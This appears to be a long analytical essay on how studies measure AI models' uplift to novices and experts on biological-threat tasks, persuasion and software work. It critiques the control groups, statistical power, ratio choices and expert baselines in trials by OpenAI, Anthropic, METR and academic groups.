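Both readings are defensible. The correction protects against picking a lucky result from a long list, but it suits a search through unrelated hypotheses better than it suits 50 overlapping tests of one question. If GPT-4 helped a little with every task, each separate test might miss the effect while a test of the total would show it. With 25 people in each group, a single one-sided test has an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 0.7 standard deviations. After a correction for 50 tests, the effect has to be about 1.2 standard deviations for the same chance of detection, which is very large.

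OpenAI paired its strict correction with one-sided tests, which can detect only improvement and so reach significance more easily than two-sided tests. The footnote would deserve more weight than the main text if OpenAI chose total accuracy as its main measure before seeing the data, and less if it chose it afterwards. At a minimum, a significant one-sided result at the 5% level means that the 90% confidence interval for the difference in total accuracy lay entirely above zero, so "no effect" is an odd way to summarize it.

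OpenAI said that GPT-4 might increase experts' ability to find information about biological threats, and warned that standard statistical methods guard against false alarms even though missing a real danger could do far more harm. Its summary nonetheless described the uplift as "at most" mild. Supporting that wording requires a confidence interval whose upper end is still mild, but OpenAI acknowledged that its sample could detect only very large effects. It also had not decided how large an effect would be dangerous.

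### From an uplift ratio to a safety threshold

Anthropic tried to answer that question for its own models before interpreting its results. Few developers had run comparable experiments by then. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (July 2025) compares seven developers and lists only Anthropic as having run one, so it evidently did not count OpenAI's trial of GPT-4.

Anthropic requires AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards for a model that could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and use them. To find out whether Claude Opus 4 could do this, Anthropic gave groups of 8 to 10 contractors up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the other groups also had Claude with its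 safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed list of the necessary steps.

In its system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, the document on testing and safeguards that it published with the models, Anthropic reports an average score of 25% ± 13% for the control group, 42% ± 11% with Sonnet 4, and 63% ± 13% with Opus 4. It defines uplift as a ratio:

*uplift = average score with the model ÷ average score of the control group*

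This came to 2.53 for Opus 4 and 1.70 for Sonnet 4. The older Claude Sonnet 3.7 had reached 1.53 in a previous round, after Deloitte updated its grading.

Anthropic judged these ratios against two limits based on its analysis of the threat. It had concluded that an uplift of 2.8 or less would keep risk acceptable and that an uplift of 5 or more would create significant additional risk. Those limits were for help with a real attack. A written exercise is a much weaker stand-in, but Anthropic applied a similar limit to it to be cautious. The card gives the limits but not the calculation behind them. In it, Anthropic says that its estimates of real-world uplift rely on a probabilistic model and that it is unsure how well evaluation results carry over.

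Opus 4's ratio of 2.53 was below the lower limit of 2.8, so applying the limit strictly would have cleared the model. Anthropic instead called the result close enough that it could not rule out the need for ASL-3. The small size of the groups supports that decision. The card doesn't explain beside the results what its ± figures measure. If they are standard deviations, and each group had nine people, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from roughly 1.7 to 4. If they are standard errors, the interval is much wider. Either way, the trial could not show that the uplift was below 2.8.

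The ratio also depends heavily on the control group. With Opus 4's score fixed at 63%, a control score of 20% would have given a ratio of 3.15, above the lower limit, and a control score of 30% would have given 2.1, below it. Both control scores are well within the ±13% that Anthropic reported. A slightly weaker or stronger set of contractors could therefore have changed whether the ratio exceeded the limit.

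The upper limit was worse, because nobody could reach it. *Claude 4 You*, a post on LessWrong, includes the objection that five times 25% is 125%, and a reply admitting that the measure behaves oddly near its maximum. The highest possible ratio in this trial was 4. Anthropic's alternative upper limit was a "raw uplift" of 0.8. If that means the difference between the two average scores, it was also impossible to reach, because 25% plus 80 points is 105%. The lower limit did work, since it corresponded to a score of 70%, just 7 points above what people achieved with Opus 4.

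The trial was only part of the evidence for Anthropic's decision to release Opus 4 under ASL-3 and Sonnet 4 under the lower ASL-2. Deloitte's specialists talked with Opus 4 and noted substantially increased risk in certain parts of acquiring a weapon. Opus 4 also did two long virology tasks without human participants. Its best score in five attempts on one was 83%, above the 80% at which Anthropic considered the ASL-3 threshold reached, and it scored 72% on the other. Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 protections* describes the protections for Opus 4 as a precaution that the company could remove if it later concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold.

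Anthropic also chose to compare its models with the internet. The system card measures success relative to the tools available in 2023, so each new Claude model's result includes everything that AI has added since then. If Anthropic had compared Opus 4 with Sonnet 3.7 instead, the ratio would have been about 1.65 (2.53 ÷ 1.53), and the case for stronger safeguards would have looked much weaker.

Anthropic used the older model, Sonnet 3.7, as the comparator in another part of the same card, a set of questions about creative but harmless biology. Opus 4 scored 0.45 and Sonnet 3.7 scored 0.41, which Anthropic took as weak evidence against a large increase in ability. It declined to rely on this comparison and warned of a "frog-boiling effect", in which gradual changes hide when a model crosses an important threshold.

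Comparisons with earlier models continued in 2026. *Rewriting Threshold Classification under Uncertainty* (Samadi, 2026) describes a table in Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report that compares Claude Opus 4.6 with Claude Sonnet 4 on chemical and biological evaluations. Sonnet 4 is a useful baseline because Anthropic had judged that it did not need ASL-3 safeguards. The table therefore shows how far Opus 4.6 had moved beyond a model whose risk Anthropic had already accepted, not how much it adds to a web search. Experiments with people also continued, and a 2026 Anthropic system card lists a "Creative Biology Uplift Trial" among its biological tests.

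### The same control group, opposite policies

RAND's researchers said their result suggested that language models did not substantially increase the risk of biological attacks. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI used null results like this one to argue against the case for restricting open-weight models. A year later, however, a trial with an internet-only control group helped to justify tighter restrictions. In *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, Perrigo reported for TIME that Opus 4 had advised novices more effectively than earlier models in internal tests, and that Anthropic had tightened its safeguards in response.

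Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) attributes the change to the models, which were substantially better in mid-2025 than in late 2023. That is probably a large part of it, but other differences between the studies could also have raised the uplift. RAND's teams had to work around refusals, whereas Anthropic removed the safeguards. RAND also mostly recruited researchers with relevant experience, who had less to learn from a model. Its teams had seven weeks, long enough to find by searching much of what a model might supply in an afternoon, while Anthropic's contractors had two days at most. A short deadline favours the faster tool, but a real attacker might have months. Nobody can tell from these three studies how much of the difference came from better models.

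The organisations also treated uncertainty differently. Mouton and colleagues looked for evidence of added risk, found none, and concluded that planning such an attack was beyond the models of the time, though they said their results could not rule out risk. Anthropic looked for evidence that its model was safe enough for weaker safeguards, and applied the stronger ones when that evidence fell short. An inconclusive study therefore leads to more precaution under Anthropic's rule, whereas a rule that requires proof of marginal risk adds none and gives developers who want to avoid restrictions a reason to keep their trials small.

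Anthropic's rule seems better suited to a catastrophic risk, but small trials will almost always be inconclusive, so a developer that follows the rule will often restrict harmless models, which will then refuse honest users unnecessarily. Larger studies would remedy this, but OpenAI pointed out that they are expensive and that every repetition exposes another group of people to information about biological threats.

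### What a written plan leaves out

All three studies graded documents, and a better document doesn't necessarily mean a better chance of success. A plan that gets nine of ten essential steps right might score 90% and still fail completely. Every participant in Anthropic's trial made at least one critical error, including those with Opus 4. If each of those errors would have stopped a real attack, the chance of success was zero in both groups. The ratio of 2.53 compares how much of the plan each group got right, so it can't be substituted for *p₁ ÷ p₀* in the formula for marginal risk. OpenAI reduced this problem by giving no credit for steps that depended on an earlier step the participant had missed. It also counted how many people scored at least 8 out of 10. That number was higher with GPT-4 for almost every question, but again not significantly.

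Written answers can also overstate how much a model helps. OpenAI noticed that people with GPT-4 wrote longer answers with more of the relevant details, and suggested that people with only the internet might have found the same details without writing them down. Some of the gain in completeness may therefore have come from help with writing, which a terrorist wouldn't need.

These studies' largest omission is the physical work of producing and using a weapon. Mouton and colleagues found only 36 attacks with biological weapons among the 209,706 in the Global Terrorism Database, which covers about 50 years, and the median number of deaths in those 36 attacks was zero. OpenAI was surprised how easily its participants found dangerous information online without AI, and inferred that laboratory access and expertise were more likely than information to be the bottleneck. If so, a model could double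 the quality of written plans while barely changing the number of successful attacks.

The laboratory might also be less of an obstacle than this suggests. Much of the skill in biology is tacit knowledge, such as recognising from a slight visual cue that a reaction has finished, and many researchers thought novices could not learn it from text. In 2024, Anthropic ran a pilot in which eight people carried out basic laboratory procedures, some with Claude and some with only the internet. It found no sign of uplift, but everyone did surprisingly well, including those without Claude. The pilot provides limited evidence because it was small, the tasks were simple, and the control group did well enough to leave Claude little room to help. Anthropic and other sponsors funded a larger laboratory study, and in 2026 researchers published a trial with enough novices to test the question properly.

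## Why did two 2026 studies with the same kind of control group disagree?

In February 2026, two groups of researchers reported how much AI models help novices with biology. Both compared novices who had models and the internet with novices who had only the internet. In a laboratory trial of 153 people, 5.2% of those with models completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without. In a study of 57 people working at computers, the researchers reported that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without. Much of the gap between these results comes from what the researchers chose to measure. The laboratory trial does not show that models add nothing, nor does the second study show that they quadruple the danger.

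### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the laboratory trial, which ran in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. Most participants were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. They had 39 four-hour sessions to attempt five tasks, which used harmless materials and together imitated how a laboratory makes a virus from its genetic sequence. Staff set the goals but taught nothing except safety, so participants had to work out the methods themselves and choose the right supplies from a list that included irrelevant ones.

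The researchers registered their main outcome in advance, which was completing three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with models completed all three, as did five of the 76 without. The ratio of the two rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. One more success in the model group would have made the rates nearly equal.

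| Task | Internet only | Internet and models | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 78% | 82% | 1.05 |
| Growing cells | 55% | 69% | 1.25 |
| Assembling DNA | 18% | 16% | 0.85 |
| Producing a harmless virus | 12% | 18% | 1.54 |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% | 1.58 |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 |

None of these differences was statistically significant. The difference in growing cells came closest to significance (p = 0.059), and it was significant among the people who attended nearly every session.

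The researchers then analysed all five tasks together, using a statistical model in which the evidence on each task informs the estimates for the others. By this estimate, AI models make success on a "typical" task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. (A credible interval contains the true value with the stated probability, if the statistical model's assumptions hold.) The estimated probability that AI models helped at all was 85.5%. The pooled estimate uses far more of the data than the count of nine people who finished, but the researchers chose this analysis after seeing a disappointing main result, so it is a reasonable guess rather than confirmation that AI models help.

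### Eight sets of questions

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of problems to solve at a computer ("in silico"). Six sets were written questions, many about troubleshooting laboratory procedures. The other two were coding or design exercises with several stages. Novices had up to an hour and a half for most questions and up to 13 hours for the longest exercise.

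People with models did better than people with only the internet on seven of the eight sets. They scored 27.7% against 5.1% on a test of practical virology, and 41.3% against 10.4% on a test about human pathogens. Over the whole study, models raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%.

That last comparison doesn't quite fit the headline figure, since 17% is only 3.4 times 5%. The published interval for the 4.16, which runs from 2.63 to 6.87, is for an odds ratio, and the 4.16 appears to be one too. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Starting from 5%, an odds ratio of 4.16 leads to an accuracy of about 18%:

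*odds ratio = (0.18 ÷ 0.82) ÷ (0.05 ÷ 0.95) ≈ 4.2*

*ratio of accuracies = 0.18 ÷ 0.05 = 3.6*

Hong and colleagues reported ratios of success rates, so the second line is the fairer comparison. Converting the ends of the interval the same way gives roughly 2.4 to 5.3, which slightly overlaps the laboratory estimate of 0.74 to 2.62.

The choice of ratio matters even more when success is common. In the laboratory, the success rate for growing cells rose from 55% to 69%, which is a ratio of 1.25 but an odds ratio of about 1.8. A 55% success rate can't quadruple, because it would exceed 100%, but an odds ratio of 4 was possible and would have meant a success rate of about 83%.

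### What accounts for the rest of the gap?

Better models probably don't explain the disagreement, because participants in both studies could use OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, although few participants in the computer study used Claude Opus 4. Safeguards don't explain it either. Zhang and colleagues found the larger effect with the models' safeguards in place, while Hong and colleagues used models without safety classifiers, the filters that screen for dangerous requests.

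One obvious difference is that a model can answer a written question by itself, while a participant in a laboratory still has to do the work by hand. In the computer study, about 80% of the participants with models asked for direct answers to key questions at least once, and the models working alone often scored higher than the people using them. Part of the measured uplift therefore came from participants passing on the model's answers, which they may have barely understood.

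The clearest gain in the laboratory was in growing cells, which depends on sterile technique and on judging by eye whether the cells are healthy. There was no gain in assembling DNA, although that task begins with planning that anyone can do on a computer. The results therefore don't fit a pattern in which models help with text and not with manual skill. Hong and colleagues found that the models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong supplies. People with models first requested supplies sooner than the control group, but they requested the *right* supplies no sooner. A novice can't easily recognise such mistakes, and days of work may pass before anything visibly fails.

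Using the models more didn't predict success at growing cells. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Over the eight weeks, people with models became less confident that the models were helping, while people in the control group became more convinced that models would have helped them.

#### Finishing, progressing and answering correctly

The main outcome in the laboratory gave no credit for partial success. Someone who grew the cells and produced the virus but made one mistake in the DNA counted the same as someone who never started. When Hong and colleagues broke four of the tasks into 22 steps, a larger share of the model group than of the control group reached each of 21 steps. These comparisons largely repeat each other, because anyone who reaches the fourth step has already passed the first three, so their agreement is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would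 be. A separate analysis for each task estimated an 81% to 96% probability that models helped people get further.

Even within one trial, with the same participants and control group, the answer depends on the outcome measured. Models made no detectable difference to whether people finished, but they probably helped people progress. The first result is more relevant to whether a novice would succeed within two months, and the second to whether a novice might succeed given a year.

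Zhang and colleagues also used strict scoring, but with the opposite effect on the ratio. Three of their sets, including the virology test, asked participants to select every correct statement from a list, and the main score gave no credit for a partly correct selection. Suppose that each question has six statements, and that a novice judges each one correctly 60% of the time without a model and 75% of the time with one. These figures are invented, and they treat the six judgements as independent. The chance of getting the whole question right is then:

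*without a model: 0.60⁶ ≈ 4.7%*

*with a model: 0.75⁶ ≈ 17.8%*

The model helps with all six statements, and the scoring multiplies the six gains together, so a gain of a quarter in each judgement improves the score almost fourfold. In the laboratory, a person also had to get several things right, but the models didn't help with one of the three core tasks, and failing that task cancelled any gain on the others.

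Zhang and colleagues also counted how many changes each answer needed to become correct, and people with models did better on that measure too. The uplift was therefore real, but "four times as accurate" refers to accuracy on entire questions, not to how much better people understood the biology.

The only set on which models didn't help was the longest, a six-part virology exercise. People with only the internet scored 58% and people with models scored 53%, a difference that was not significant. Zhang and colleagues suggest this was because they had given everyone the key scientific paper, so nobody had to search for it. If so, much of the uplift on the other sets may have come from help with finding information, and giving the control group more of that information would have reduced it. However, the exercise had only about 15 participants, and the researchers accidentally left out part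 of the instructions, so this explanation needs further research.

#### Hours and weeks

The trial's laboratory sessions add up to 156 hours, which is enough time for a person who searches slowly to catch up. Half of the people with models had grown cells by about day 31, and half of the control group by about day 45. If the trial had stopped after a month, the difference in success rates would probably have been larger than it was at the end.

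In the computer study, more time within the limits seems to have helped the control group little. Their scores hardly rose between checkpoints, while the scores of people with models improved on most of the sets. Many in the control group may have been stuck because they couldn't follow what they had found. One wrote that the available resources were far too complex to understand. A few more hours would not have solved that problem, but eight weeks of practice might have.

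#### Who got the models?

In Hong and colleagues' study, an independent statistician randomly assigned participants to groups, and the people who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from. The two groups, of 76 and 77 people, were similar in education, biology experience and attitudes to AI.

The computer study had two cohorts. The researchers randomly assigned 47 people with scientific or technical backgrounds to work with or without models, usually on a single coding or design task. The other ten, whose fields included English, film and psychology, switched between having models and not having them with each question. According to the study's plan, these ten supplied about 390 of the roughly 450 attempts.

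Alternation compares people with themselves, so a gifted participant can't skew the result by landing in one group. But someone who learns about viruses from a model still knows it when they later work without the model, which would make the uplift look smaller. Someone who finds a question hopeless without a model might also stop early, since the ten participants were mostly staff paid by the hour with no reward for correct answers. That would make the uplift look larger. Ten people are also a small sample for drawing conclusions about novices in general, however many questions they answered.

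These weaknesses probably don't account for the result. For one of the coding tasks, the researchers randomly assigned people from a separate cohort, and those with models scored 78%, compared with 17% for those without. A gap that large makes it hard to attribute all of the uplift to the alternation.

A regulator can therefore learn less from the shared comparator than it seems. "Internet only" specifies the control group's resources, but not the task, the time limit or the criteria for success. Averaging 1.4 and 4.2 would give a number that describes neither study. In the formula for marginal risk, the results belong to different steps of an attack. One step is getting the information right, and the other is carrying out separate procedures in a laboratory that someone else has equipped. A real attacker would need to do both, and also obtain materials, set up the laboratory and combine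 the procedures into one project. Neither study tested those last three tasks.

### Why so few people finished

When Hong and colleagues planned the trial, they expected 18.8% of the control group and 40.4% of the model group to complete the core tasks. With a difference that large, 75 people in each group would give a 90% chance of a significant result. Specialists and experienced forecasters predicted lower rates of 12% and 27%, which were still much too high.

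The planning figures came from pilot simulations, and they were wrong about only two of the three tasks:

| Core task | Planned success, internet only | Actual success, internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Growing cells | 53% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA | 58.5% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus | 42% | 12% |
| All three | 18.8% | 6.6% |

The researchers concluded that the procedures were much harder for novices than expert advisers and pilot tests had suggested. The schedule probably added to the difficulty, because participants could attempt to produce the virus only after they had kept cells alive. Slow progress on the first task therefore left less time for the last.

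With so few successes, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 2, which would mean 6.6% of the control group finishing and about 12% of the group with models. By the usual formula, an 80% chance of detecting the same effect would take about 320 people in each group, or about 640 people in a laboratory for eight weeks.

The completions also came from a small number of capable people. In the control group, 14 people assembled DNA and nine produced the virus. If success at one task had been unrelated to success at the other, fewer than two people would be expected to do both, but at least five did. Random assignment splits capable people evenly on average, but the entire trial had only nine finishers, so the ratio would have changed a great deal if two of them had been assigned to the other group.

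Anthropic's 2024 laboratory pilot had the reverse problem, a control group that did too well. A comparison is most informative when a moderate share of the control group succeeds, but tasks that produce that share are hard to find when nobody has tried them on novices.

The 6.6% describes untrained students who had two months to learn and free use of a fully equipped laboratory, so it would also be a mistake to treat it as a reassuring estimate of the danger without AI. It would be too low for an attacker with a biology degree and no deadline, and too high for someone without such a laboratory.

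### Keeping AI out of the control group

An internet-only control group was harder to arrange in 2025 than in 2023, because search engines now show AI summaries at the top of their results. Hong and colleagues gave participants laptops and phones and blocked AI tools, including these summaries, on the devices and the network. Participants could read forums and social media but not post, comment or vote. The researchers also blocked email and messaging to prevent outside help, and forbade research at home.

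At the end, they asked the control group whether they had used AI anyway. Sixty-five said they never had, two said they had used it once, two said they had used it occasionally, and seven didn't answer. Excluding the four who said they had used it didn't change any conclusion.

Contamination of this kind makes an effect look smaller. If a share *c* of the control group secretly gets the full benefit of the models, then:

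*measured difference = (1 − c) × true difference*

Four of the 76 people said they had used AI, so *c* is about 5%. If all seven who didn't answer had also used it, *c* would be 14%, and the true difference in growing cells would be about 16 points rather than 13.6. Some people may have lied, but cheating could hide a large effect only if a great many of them had.

Zhang and colleagues relied more on trust. They told control participants to use a search setting without AI summaries and logged every use of the models on their own platform, but they could not rule out that people used AI elsewhere. The researchers thought this unlikely because most of the people answering the written questions worked in person and earned nothing extra for correct answers. In a problem unrelated to AI, a few participants found some of the exact questions online, so the researchers stopped collecting data early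 on one set.

Both control groups were therefore reasonably free of AI, but it is less clear whose situation they represent. In the summer of 2025, a person who searched the web for how to grow cells would often have received an AI-written answer without asking for one. The researchers had to remove such answers to recreate "the internet" as earlier studies meant it.

Hong and colleagues also took away human help, and that restriction is easier to defend. A student whose experiment failed would normally ask someone for help, but a terrorist has good reason not to describe the problem on a public forum. Some attackers might avoid commercial chatbots for the same reason, since the company could read the conversation. That concern doesn't apply to open-weight models, which people can run on their own computers.

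The AI-free group resembles the world before these models more than it resembles the alternatives people have now, so both results describe AI as a whole rather than any single model. The participants could choose among several companies' products, and if one had disappeared halfway through, most of its users would presumably have switched to another, not to a search engine with the AI removed.

Even as a copy of the past, the control group is imperfect. Blocking AI tools doesn't remove web pages that other people have written with AI. People who are used to asking a chatbot may also have become worse at searching. If so, a control group in 2026 would do worse than the same people would have done in 2022, which would inflate the measured effect of the models. Neither study measured this.

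### When people refuse to work without AI

METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, found that an AI-free condition can also drive participants away from studies of software development (METR, 2026). In an experiment in early 2025, experienced open-source developers listed tasks from their own projects, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI for each one. They took 19% longer when they could use AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%).

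METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who completed more than 800 tasks. This time the original developers took 18% less time with AI, and the new ones took 4% less. Both confidence intervals included zero. METR believes the true benefit was probably larger, but describes its data as only very weak evidence of how much larger.

More developers than before declined to take part because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. Another completed none of the tasks for which METR had ruled out AI.

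Random assignment can't correct for this, because it happens after people have decided which tasks to submit. Suppose a developer has ten tasks of equal length, and AI would save 10% of the time on six of them and 80% on the other four. The average saving across all ten is 38%. If the developer doesn't submit those four, even a perfectly run experiment will measure a saving of only 10%.

Besides reluctance to give up AI, lower pay probably put some people off, since METR had cut it from $150 an hour to $50. METR also had trouble measuring time because some developers worked on something else while an AI agent was busy. Some selection was already present in the first experiment. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a post on LessWrong, a participant recalls holding back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk having to do without AI. The original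 finding of a 19% slowdown may therefore also have been biased against AI.

METR decided to change the design. The options it listed include shorter experiments with better pay, fixed tasks that the researchers choose, and assigning each developer to work either always or never with AI. It expects the last option to reduce selection bias in tasks but increase it in people, since a developer who dislikes giving up AI for half the work is unlikely to give it up for all of it.

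The laboratory trial shows little sign of the same problem. Twelve people in the control group and 13 in the model group left early or missed too many sessions, so working without AI didn't drive more people out. The two groups also reported similar frustration. The tasks were new to the participants and nothing in their lives depended on them, so they had less to lose by working without AI than a developer with software to deliver. However, Hong and colleagues excluded anyone who refused random assignment, and people who rely heavily on AI may never have applied.

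Novices working on assigned tasks are probably the easiest people to keep away from AI. Trained biologists who use models every day will be harder to keep away, and a study of how much AI helps skilled attackers would need them in its control group. If the heaviest users refuse to join, the study will leave out those who have learned to get the most from the models and will probably underestimate the uplift.

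## What does a comparison with human experts show?

Comparing novices who use a model with novices who have only the internet shows how much the model adds, but such a trial can take months. A quicker option is to give the model hard questions and compare its score with that of trained specialists. In 2025, for instance, researchers reported that several models could solve virology problems better than virologists with PhDs. However, claims that AI "beats experts" come from different kinds of experiment, and each kind is relevant to a different threat model.

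| Comparison | Threat model |
|---|---|
| A model alone, against experts | An attacker who can't recruit a specialist consults a model instead |
| Novices with a model, against experts | More people become capable of an attack |
| Experts with a model, against experts without one | People who are already capable become more dangerous |

Only the comparison in the last row measures uplift, because both groups have similar training and only one has the model. If novices with a model outscore experts, the gap reflects both the model's help and the difference in training. If a model outscores experts by itself, the comparison doesn't test whether people can use its advice.

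### The Virology Capabilities Test

Götting and colleagues published the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) in 2025 to test whether models could give practical help in a laboratory. A typical question describes an experiment that has gone wrong and asks for the most likely cause. The researchers wanted questions that a web search couldn't answer, including some that depend on what experienced colleagues teach each other in person. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that the full set has 279 questions, 172 of which require images.

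Chow reports in *AI Outsmarts Virus Experts in the Lab, Raising Biohazard Fears* that virologists with PhDs averaged 22.1% on a test in their declared areas of expertise. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 37.6%. Zhang and colleagues, who later used the same test, report that experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use any resources except language models and colleagues. The leading model did better than 94% of the virologists, even within their own specialities.

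An average of 22% seems low for experts. Part of the explanation is the all-or-nothing scoring, which Zhang and colleagues also used. If every question again has six statements that people judge independently, the two scores correspond to these rates of success on single statements:

*virologists: 0.78⁶ ≈ 22%*

*o3: 0.87⁶ ≈ 43%*

An adviser who gets 87% of the details right is better than one who gets 78% right, and one wrong detail can ruin a laboratory experiment. But "twice as accurate as virologists" probably exaggerates the gap.

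The result also depends on which expert the model is compared with. OpenAI tested several models on multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory knowledge for its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). All of them beat 63%, the score of a PhD-level expert at the 80th percentile, but none beat 80%, the score of a "consensus" expert who always chooses the experts' most common answer. OpenAI could truthfully have reported either that its models were better than most experts or that they were worse than the expert consensus. The 63% figure is more relevant for an attacker who might otherwise find one good specialist, and the 80% figure is more relevant for an organisation with a team of specialists.

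Researchers don't define the expert baseline consistently, even within a paper. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) uses the 80th-percentile expert for one biology test, the consensus answer for another and the average expert for a third. There may be good reasons for each choice, but a developer who has already seen the scores can often choose a definition that supports the conclusion they want.

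### What makes an expert baseline fair?

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, drew on Wei and colleagues' work on human baselines for a standard on how developers should report chemical and biological tests. Their requirements for human baselines cover four matters:

- **Sampling.** Developers should state how many people took part, what qualifications they had and how the researchers recruited them. Ideally, a calculation of statistical power determines the number. Developers should also disclose likely bias, for example if every expert came from the same research group.
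- **Effort.** They should describe how they got people to perform well, including the time, resources and incentives they provided. Experts who rush through a test will set too low a bar.
- **Equal conditions.** They should disclose any important difference between the test for people and the test for the model, such as a shortened version for people.
- **Reporting.** They should publish the human scores with a measure of uncertainty, because otherwise readers can't tell whether a gap is due to chance.

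These are mainly rules about disclosure, so a developer could follow all of them and still use a poor baseline. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) goes further on equal conditions and recommends giving people the same instructions, answer format and tools as the AI system. It also recommends testing a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. That sample suits the paper's purpose of comparing AI with people in general, but it wouldn't show whether a model can replace a virologist.

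*TasteVal* (2026), which tests how well AI systems choose and interpret experiments, shows how much work a demanding baseline takes. The researchers recruited 24 people with directly relevant research experience and paid each one to study the field for 4 to 16 hours before starting. At least two people attempted every task, with the same time and computing power as the AI systems and the same AI model to write their code. The researchers used the best human attempt as the baseline.

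The virology test met some of these standards. Its experts answered questions in their own fields and could use the internet. But they worked alone for half an hour, while a virologist with a failed experiment would normally ask a colleague and might think about the problem for days. These limits are reasonable for comparing knowledge, but they understate the help that an attacker could get from a willing virologist.

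The format of a test can also put experts at a disadvantage. *ABC-Bench* (2026) presents several biological design tasks as programming problems, including some that specialists would usually do by hand or with dedicated design software. Its experts therefore needed at least two years of programming experience as well as a biology PhD. If a model outscores the experts, it may do so partly because it writes better code. *ABC-Bench* also acknowledges that researchers have no agreed definition of an "expert".

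### Novices with models against experts

Zhang and colleagues had expert scores for four of their eight sets of questions, and novices with models did better than the experts on three of the four. These are the results for the three biology sets that used the virology test's format:

| Questions | Novices with models | Experts with the internet |
|---|---|---|
| Practical virology (the VCT) | 27.7% | 22.2% |
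| Human pathogens | 41.3% | 31.0% |
| Molecular biology | 25.3% | 32.5% |

The novices had up to an hour and a half for each question, at least three times as long as the experts had. The extra time probably isn't the main reason for their success, since novices with only the internet had just as long and scored about 5% on the virology questions. But experts know what to look for, so they might have used the extra hour better.

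The differences are also small for a study of this size. Zhang and colleagues planned about 120 attempts at the virology questions, roughly half of them with models. With 60 independent attempts, a score of 27.7% has a 95% confidence interval of about 16% to 39%, which includes the experts' 22.2%. By the same calculation, neither of the other two differences in the table is statistically significant. This calculation treats the attempts as independent, although they all came from the same ten novices. The study is good evidence that models brought novices' scores close to the experts', but it only weakly supports the claim that the novices scored higher.

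On the molecular biology questions, whether AI appears to surpass experts depends on whether the model is tested alone or with novices using it. A model working alone scored 49.2%, well above the experts' 32.5%, but novices with models scored only 25.3%. Models alone also did better than novices with models on LAB-Bench, a set of questions about practical biology research, scoring 60.5% compared with 42.2%.

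The main exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions from many fields. Novices with models scored 27.8%, compared with 21.1% for the best model alone. Zhang and colleagues suggest that people add more to open-ended tasks. However, this was the set they cut short, and they had planned only 18 attempts at it.

Novices may do worse than the model because they can't tell when to trust it. About 83% of novices with access to models tried to verify the answers, and about half expressed uncertainty when models disagreed. Novices who deferred more to the models generally scored higher. If too little deference is the whole problem, the gap could close quickly, since people can easily learn to copy an answer. But deferring helps only when the model is right, and the models in the laboratory trial were often wrong.

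### Experts with models against experts without them

Skilled attackers get less attention than novices, although they may be more likely to carry out the first AI-assisted biological attack. SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* predicts that the first offenders will be people who were almost capable already and got a little extra help. Neither a model's score nor a novice's score shows how much these people would gain.

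An early study of this kind was OpenAI's 2024 trial, in which biologists with GPT-4 did slightly better than biologists without it. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) describes later trials at Anthropic, in which uplift for experts rose from 1.82 with Claude Opus 4 to 1.97 with Claude Opus 4.5, just below the limit of 2 that Anthropic had set in advance. Anthropic then judged Claude Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5 and found that it made more critical errors. Over the same period, models' scores on tests of practical biological knowledge kept rising, so a newer model with a higher score isn't necessarily more useful to an expert.

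A ratio can also make help for experts look unimportant. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) points out that states and similarly well-resourced groups may get less relative uplift because they are already capable, but that a modest improvement for them could matter more in absolute terms. Suppose a model raises a novice's chance of success from 1% to 3% and an expert team's chance from 40% to 50%. The novice's chance triples while the team's grows by only a quarter, but the team gains 10 percentage points to the novice's 2. The paper recommends reporting uplift separately for different groups of users and levels of expertise.

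### AI against professional persuaders

Persuasion is a useful second case because researchers can measure the outcome itself, a change in someone's opinion. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had people discuss a British political issue by text with either an AI model or a human persuader. Participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which typically lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI model about a non-political topic.

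| Human persuaders | Their effect, compared with the control group | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

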